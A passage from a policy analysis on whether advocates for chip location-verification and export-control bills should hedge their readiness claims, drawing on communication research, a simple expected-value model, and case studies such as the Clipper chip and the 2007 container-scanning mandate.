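These results may not hold for advocates addressing Congress. The unemployment figures came from official statisticians, whom BBC readers already trusted, and no lobbyist was attacking the figures. Aides expect an advocacy group to be biased, so giving a range might help its reputation more than it would help a statistics office's, or it might give a hostile reader an excuse to stop reading.

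The experiments also dealt with facts about the present. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people tend to dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. Questions about readiness involve both present facts and future events. A laboratory could establish whether someone can extract the key from an H100 today, but whether Nvidia will release a suitable update within a year depends on decisions it hasn't yet made.

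The largest gap is between trust and support. A lawmaker can believe an estimate and still have no interest in the bill, or support a bill after hearing a claim that an aide distrusts. Kerr and colleagues found this gap in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. British participants read either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Participants rated the balanced message as more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly.

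That result counts against the assumption that honesty wins votes by earning trust. But the balanced message differed from the other in several ways. It described disadvantages as well as uncertainties, and learning about a disadvantage is a good reason to support something less. In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people were equally willing to get vaccinated whichever type of message they read.

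### Which hedges are costly?

Among kinds of hedging, vague wording has the strongest evidence against it. In experiments on the public, it reduced trust more than a numerical range did, and it gives an aide nothing to put in a bill. Nobody has tested it on officials in the same way, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to like it more. An advocate loses nothing by replacing "significant uncertainties remain" with a number where one exists.

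Stating a range appears to reduce trust only a little. How much it reduces support probably depends on how wide the range is, as the aid workers' allocations suggest. The main honest way for an advocate to avoid losing support is to get better evidence, though listing fewer unimportant doubts also helps. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* asserts that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, and advises scientists to identify the uncertainties that matter most for the decision. For example, it matters little to Congress whether a landmark server costs $20,000 or $30,000 a year, but whether a smuggler can fake a chip's location for $500 or $500,000 could determine whether the system is worth building.

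Nobody seems to have measured how much support a proposal loses when its recommendations are conditional, but there are reasons to think the loss is small. The aid workers' willingness to pay for research suggests that people like to learn more before they commit themselves. The Chip Security Act also gained support while its drafters were adding assessments and alternatives, although they may have added these to win over people who objected to the original bill.

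A conditional recommendation also works for officials who insist on a yes or no. The European Food Safety Authority advises officials who want to know whether a food is safe, not the probability that it is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* argues that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once officials define that level, scientists can say "safe" or "not safe" without qualification. Congress could do the same with "ready". If a bill required pings to survive 95 of 100 attacks by a hired team, an engineer could test them and report whether they were ready.

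Opponents may still quote a caveat against a proposal. In a discussion published by the National Academies, a speaker recalled how the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty by arguing that the health effects of smoking were unclear. But a vague admission is easier to exploit than a specific one. A critic can stretch "significant uncertainties remain" to cover anything. "We don't know whether a key costs more than $5,000 to extract, and the bill pays for a test" is harder to use against the bill, because the critic has to explain what is wrong with the test.

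### Hedged AI proposals that survived

At least one cautious paper on chips was influential. The 2024 IAPS study of location checks had plenty of caveats, but its main idea still reached Congress within about a year.

However, campaigners and politicians dropped the caveats and repeated the finding in stronger words, which may be partly why the study succeeded. Something similar happened with minimum alcohol pricing. Researchers at the University of Sheffield modelled how a minimum price per unit would affect health, and the Scottish Parliament passed such a law in 2012. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an interview study of the UK debate, found that many interviewees thought the model's uncertainties were often communicated inadequately. The people responsible for presenting the model knew the risk of sounding too certain. One academic didn't expect ministers to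 promise "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted them to admit that the figure was an estimate.

Researchers can learn from these cases that a cautious paper can lead to a policy, because someone else may promote its proposal. But the paper's caveats may never reach the people who vote on the policy, so researchers who want to preserve them should attach them to the main finding or build them into the recommendation.

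Neglected proposals are harder to study, but Green-Lowe compiled a list of eleven that he considered orphaned. For most of them, he named a missing document or figure. For example, researchers had proposed that AI companies commit to sharing enormous profits with the public, and had suggested brackets for how much to share, but nobody had drafted a clause for a company's charter. Supporters of compulsory AI insurance hadn't worked out the minimum cover. Writing more confidently would not have produced the clause or the figure. Green-Lowe was arguing for more drafting, so he may have noticed missing drafts more readily than other problems.

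Firm and detailed proposals, such as the Center for AI Policy's model legislation and the GAIN AI Act, have failed too.

None of these cases shows how much hedging matters, because nobody knows how many hedged papers were written and forgotten. If think tanks publish 200 proposals and Congress adopts 10 confident ones and 5 hedged ones, an observer can't tell whether confident proposals do better without knowing how many of the 200 were hedged, as the table shows.

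| Proposals published | Hedged proposals adopted | Confident proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hedged, 100 confident | 5 of 100 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| 50 hedged, 150 confident | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |

The adopted proposals are the same in both rows, but hedging looks harmful in the top row and helpful in the bottom one. Even a full count of published papers would not isolate the effect of hedging, because careful researchers hedge more about immature mechanisms, which Congress has good reasons to pass over however anyone describes them. For example, on-chip metering might fail in Congress because nobody has built it, and an observer could wrongly blame its supporters' cautious tone.

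### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would vary only the wording of a proposal. Researchers could write four versions of a two-page memo requesting the same policy, each describing the evidence in either confident, vague, numerical or conditional terms. They would randomly assign the versions to legislative offices and record which offices asked for a meeting or draft text, and which later sponsored a bill.

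Opponents quote caveats, so half the offices should receive a critical letter a week after the memo. The letter's writer would read the memo first and attack whatever looked weakest, as a real trade association would. Without the letter, the experiment would favour the confident memo, because nobody would challenge it.

Congress is probably too small for this. Suppose 10% of offices respond to the confident memo and 5% to the conditional one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of offices needed for each version is about

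n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

Comparing two versions would require 862 offices, but Congress has only 535 voting members. Four versions would require 1,724 offices, or about twice that if the researchers wanted equally reliable results for the offices that received the critical letter. The experiment is possible with the more than 7,000 state legislators, though their offices have fewer staff and may react differently. Researchers could also send each congressional office several memos on different subjects and vary the wording each time.

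The confident memo raises an ethical problem, because researchers shouldn't tell legislators that an unproven technology works. They could instead choose a policy with strong evidence behind it, so that the confident version would be true and the others would only add detail. But the experiment would then be less like the argument over pings, where the confident version goes beyond the evidence. A separate study could test that case by paying former congressional staff to choose between fictional technologies, with a bonus for choosing ones that turn out to work.

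If the defence of confident claims is right, the conditional memo should get noticeably fewer requests for draft text than the confident one, and the gap should widen after the critical letter arrives. If the gap closes instead, advocates could state their doubts with little loss of interest in their proposals.

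## When overstating readiness pays off and when it backfires

Confident proposals may pass more often than hedged ones, but a mechanism can fail after it becomes law. Whether overstating its readiness is worth it depends on how likely the mechanism is to work, how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer that harm.

### A simple model

Let q be the chance that lawmakers adopt a proposal, and p the chance that the mechanism then works by its deadline. If it works it brings a benefit V, and if it fails it causes a loss L. On average, the proposal is worth

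q[pV − (1 − p)L]

The numbers that follow are invented. V is 10 throughout. A confident proposal has a 0.3 chance of adoption, but its failure costs 8, because lawmakers who thought they had solved the problem let inspections lapse. A hedged proposal has only a 0.15 chance, but its failure costs 2, because it came with a trial and a fallback. The two are worth

Confident: 0.3[10p − 8(1 − p)] = 5.4p − 2.4

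Hedged: 0.15[10p − 2(1 − p)] = 1.8p − 0.3

These are equal when p is about 0.58. If the mechanism is more likely to work than that, society does better with the confident proposal.

People who propose a policy usually bear only part of the loss if it fails. If smugglers evade a national tracking system, taxpayers and chip owners have paid for it, while the think tank that proposed it is mostly just embarrassed. If authors value the benefit in full but bear a quarter of the loss, sounding confident benefits them whenever p is above about 0.26.

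| Chance the mechanism works | Confident, value to society | Hedged, value to society | Confident, value to author | Hedged, value to author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 1.19 |

At p = 0.4, the author prefers the confident proposal, although society would be better off with no proposal. Their interests conflict because the author's shares of the benefit and the loss are unequal. An author who received a quarter of both would switch at 0.58, as society does, so a small stake alone would not cause the conflict. Unselfish authors can make the same mistake if they believe p is 0.7 when it is 0.4.

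The case for overstating readiness depends largely on whether hedging makes a proposal less likely to be adopted, which nobody has measured in Congress. The next table keeps the confident proposal's chance of adoption at 0.3 and varies the hedged proposal's.

| Hedged proposal's chance of adoption | Confidence is better for society above | Confidence suits the author above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | p = 0.48 | p = 0.19 |
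| 0.10 | p = 0.52 | p = 0.22 |
| 0.15 | p = 0.58 | p = 0.26 |
| 0.20 | p = 0.67 | p = 0.33 |
| 0.25 | p = 0.79 | p = 0.49 |
| 0.30 | Never | Never |

If hedging doesn't make Congress less likely to act on a proposal, sounding confident never helps. But even if Congress ignored every hedged proposal, a confident one would do more harm than good whenever p was below 0.44. The claim that Congress ignores hedged proposals therefore can't justify promoting a mechanism that will probably fail, at least when failure is this harmful.

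The size of the loss depends more on the text of the law than on what campaigners say about it. If the bill already contains a fallback, such as the audits in the Chip Security Act, a failure might mean a loss of 2 however confidently advocates had talked. The confident proposal would then be worth exactly twice the hedged one at every p, which is the model's best case for overstating.

The model assumes, though, that p stays the same whatever advocates say. Lawmakers who believe a mechanism works have little reason to pay for testing it. Suppose p is 0.5 and a hedged proposal leads to a trial that raises it to 0.8. The hedged proposal is then worth 1.14 and the confident one 1.20, so the confident proposal loses most of its advantage. The model also leaves out the objection that misleading lawmakers is wrong in itself.

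### The Clipper chip

The best-known American attempt to build a government control into a commercial chip began in April 1993, when the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip. The chip would scramble telephone calls with strong encryption while letting police with legal authority unscramble them. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two databases. The chip already existed, and the administration planned to buy several thousand devices containing it, but it had not yet decided which agencies would hold the keys.

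After AT&T announced an encrypting telephone attachment in 1992, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that police could tap. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). NSA staff gave him a card containing a related chip, asked him to look for interesting uses and agreed that he could publish what he found.

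Blaze looked at how the chips stopped people from using the encryption in ways that shut out the police. Before a conversation began, each chip sent the other a 128-bit field containing its 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum. But it couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it didn't know the other chip's secret.

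So a user could cheat by filling the field with nonsense, as long as the checksum was right. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and finding a field that passed by trying random ones took about 28 minutes on average. The user then had strong encryption that the police could not open.

NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in June 1994 with a statement and a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST wrote that the designers had fully understood such attacks from the beginning. Industry had opposed any checksum and accepted one only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The serial number had also grown from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make the chips. Giving those seven bits to the checksum instead would have made the attack take 128 times as long, or about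 60 hours.

NIST reasonably argued that the attack was impractical for telephone calls, because few people will wait 28 minutes to be connected, and Blaze agreed that this limited it. The delay mattered less for stored files and email, though NIST said the production version of the card had extra safeguards. If the designers knew this in 1993, the announcement overstated what the chip could do. It promised that police would keep their ability to intercept criminals' conversations, without mentioning that a criminal willing to wait could prevent this. The outside review it offered would have covered the encryption algorithm, but the weakness was in the part designed to give police access.

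Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, and the government had abandoned the idea by the end of the decade. The flaw may have hastened this, but Blaze thinks the scheme would probably have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys was an attractive target for spies, and the scheme required expensive hardware just as encryption was becoming free software. The case is therefore weak evidence that overstating readiness made the proposal fail.

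Opponents of chip controls still cite the Clipper chip, often inaccurately. Its flaw let users block police access, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes it as having allowed unauthorised access through the back door. Blaze wrote in his paper, which NIST quoted, that none of his methods revealed the contents of anyone's encrypted messages.

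The comparison with location verification holds in one important respect, because both rely on a chip to enforce a rule that its owner may want to break. In both cases, testing with cooperative users is little help in predicting whether determined users could get around the rule. One researcher with a card and permission to publish found in months what the official announcement had left out. Location checks have had very little testing of that kind.

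A failed location check would expose less than a failure of Clipper would have. Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, and anyone who stole the key databases could have misused it. A ping reveals roughly where a chip is, and the verifier can check the chip's signature without a copy of its secret key. Buyers could also avoid Clipper by choosing another encryption product, but a Chinese laboratory that wants Nvidia's best chips has fewer substitutes. The main harm from a faulty location check would be missed smugglers, so its L is closer to 2 than to 8. Clipper is a better warning about remote off-switches, where a stolen key could seriously harm people who had broken no rule.

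### Scanning every container by 2012

In August 2007 Congress passed a law that would bar sea containers from entering the United States, starting in July 2012, unless someone at the foreign port had scanned them with imaging and radiation-detection equipment before loading.

Supporters claimed the technology was ready. Ed Markey and Jerrold Nadler, two House Democrats who led the campaign, pointed to a trial in Hong Kong where scanners at two terminals were already checking entering trucks. The scanners worked, but nobody was routinely examining the images. Congress had also ordered its own pilot in 2006, but it passed the mandate before the pilot was fully running.

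The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that customs officers in the pilot had scanned most US-bound containers at small ports but had not sustained a rate above 5% at larger ones. One problem was that scanners at the gate can check containers arriving by truck, but many containers move from ship to ship and never pass through the gate. The equipment alone would cost about $8 million for each of some 2,100 shipping lanes, or $16.8 billion in total.

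The law let the Department of Homeland Security postpone the deadline by two years at a time if it certified problems such as too many false alarms or serious delays to trade. The department postponed it in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018.

In the model's terms, Congress adopted the proposal and it failed to work by its deadline. The loss could have been larger, but customs officers kept their older system for choosing risky containers to inspect, and the department could postpone the deadline instead of stopping trade. Still, Congress had devoted attention to a requirement that nobody could meet, and the department had to keep explaining why.

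The Chip Security Act's alternatives to pings provide similar protection, so the container law more closely matches the bill's original 180-day plan. Hong Kong's scanners, like the H100 prototype, showed that the equipment worked, but the hard parts were handling the volume, dealing with awkward routes and finding people to look at the results.

### China's reaction in 2025

A proposal can backfire before any government deploys it. At the end of July 2025, two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" features in its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and Washington had just allowed the company to resume selling it.

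The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gave its reasons in a public notice. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and said unnamed American AI experts had described location and remote-shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips as mature. If anyone did say that about remote shutdown, they seriously overstated its readiness, since tamper-resistant off-switches existed only as designs.

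Nvidia responded with a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber, the company's chief security officer. Reber compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. CPO Magazine interpreted the post as addressed at least as much to US lawmakers as to China.

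Reber did leave room for location software by defending diagnostic and monitoring tools that work with the customer's knowledge and consent. That description fitted Fleet Intelligence while it was optional, but fits less well now that Nvidia plans to require some customers to use it.

It is hard to say how much harm the episode did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, and that Beijing restricted imports itself after Washington relented. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may have used the tracking proposals as an excuse. Some supporters of export controls would count fewer H20 sales to China as a benefit.

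A loss of trust among foreign buyers would be harder to dismiss. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspect that Washington controlled American AI products. If this prediction is right, the damage doesn't depend on whether the tracking works.

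A cost of this kind falls outside the brackets in the model, because people start paying it when someone makes the proposal, whether or not Congress adopts it:

q[pV − (1 − p)L] − T

Hedged proposals would also produce much of T, since even a cautious bill would propose tracking chips. Only the extra alarm caused by calling the technology mature counts against overstating its readiness. At p = 0.6, though, the confident proposal is worth just 0.06 more than the hedged one, so even a small addition to T would make the hedged one worth more.

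### What understating readiness costs

Opponents can do harm by making a useful mechanism sound impossible. Suppose the hedged proposal has a p of 0.8 and would therefore be worth 7.6 if adopted. If opponents call it infeasible and cut its chance of adoption from 0.15 to 0.05, the expected benefit to society falls by 0.76. If p were really 0.1, the same campaign would help stop a bad law and raise the expected benefit by 0.08.

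The main harm from delaying location checks is the smuggling they would have prevented. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, or about a third of China's total. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first method started with chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell. The medians were reassuringly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but the two estimates share some cases. The first also depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion, though the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two cases, those of Super Micro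 and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the missing computing power in the allegations, most of which remain unproven in court.

Smugglers moved an estimated 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. Nobody knows what share location checks would have stopped. If we assume a tenth, purely for illustration, delaying the checks by a year would have let through 48,000 H100 equivalents that they would otherwise have stopped. Using Epoch's range of smuggling estimates for 2025, that figure could be between 19,000 and 129,000. Smuggling may also have slowed since then, because investigators broke up several large operations.

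Advocates have sometimes hidden uncertainty about the problem as well as the solution. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave only the median, 140,000, in its endorsement of the bill. If the true number were 10,000, delay would do one-fourteenth as much harm as the median implies.

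Documented cases reveal little of the trade in smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India or Malaysia, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Even so, whether smuggling existed was no longer in dispute after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to senators, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

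Even an imperfect tool could have helped in the Megaspeed case. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. Regular pings could have shown which of them were still responding from permitted countries, so that inspectors could focus on the rest.

Delay can also lead governments to use cruder tools. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for every export of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork. He worried about "vilifying an entire region". His company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers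 get approved. If a trusted location check had been available earlier, BIS might have been able to offer exporters that bargain.

If Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is right, some of the delay was avoidable, because lawmakers spent months arguing about a question the company could have answered. Nvidia may have had other reasons for keeping quiet, including its problems with Chinese regulators.

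Predictions about the cost of delay can be wrong too. In the 1990s, police warned that criminals would escape them without something like Clipper. In 2011, Blaze checked the official wiretap statistics for the most recent year available. Investigators had met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had found other methods, such as retrieving messages from a suspect's computer. Export officials may likewise have substitutes for location checks, including informants and better checks on buyers.

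### Do people lose credibility when they are wrong?

Damage to authors' reputations could align their interests with society's. At p = 0.4 the author gains 0.285 by choosing confidence, and the chance that the confident proposal passes and then fails is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Hedging is therefore the better choice if the author loses credibility worth more than 0.285/0.18, or about 1.6, when the proposal fails. This assumes that a hedged author loses nothing when a risk they disclosed comes true. If people notice only one failure in four, the loss has to be worth more than 6.

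Experiments suggest that confident people can lose credibility, but only if someone checks their claims. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), participants judged witnesses in mock trials. They found confident witnesses more believable at first. After an error came to light, they trusted a witness who had been unsure about the mistaken point more than one who had been certain.

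In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers who turned out to be inaccurate got low ratings. But when feedback was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for an adviser's record if the adviser sounded sure. Congressional staff are in much the same position as people without easy access to feedback, because they seldom have time to check a technical claim.

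Other evidence is less encouraging. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, found that groups still viewed overconfident members positively after learning their actual performance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts most in demand with the media were, if anything, less accurate. Many experts whose forecasts failed said they had been nearly right or had only misjudged the timing.

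None of these studies followed policy organisations, and no published study appears to have tested whether a think tank loses access to Congress after a failed readiness claim. The penalty may be small because most bills never pass, so nobody finds out whether the mechanism would have worked. If Commerce meets the Chip Security Act's requirements with audits, advocates' claim that pings are proven may never be clearly tested. An organisation can also say it already knew about a weakness, as NIST did after Blaze's discovery.

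The container mandate did get a clear test, because its deadline passed publicly without being met. Markey won a Senate seat the following year, so the missed deadline evidently didn't keep him from higher office, though many other things affect an election.

Opponents' reputations are no easier to assess. Faisal reports that at the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Congress clearly trusted Nvidia less by then. But senators were also questioning Huang about a personal relationship that had raised national security concerns, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost trust was due to the company's earlier position on chip controls.

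When people oversell an idea, the idea's reputation may suffer instead of theirs. The White House and the NSA promoted the Clipper chip in 1993. More than thirty years later, Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law were citing its failure to argue against researchers and lawmakers who had no part in it. A think tank that oversells location checks today could create the same problem for the next group, perhaps one with a mechanism that works.
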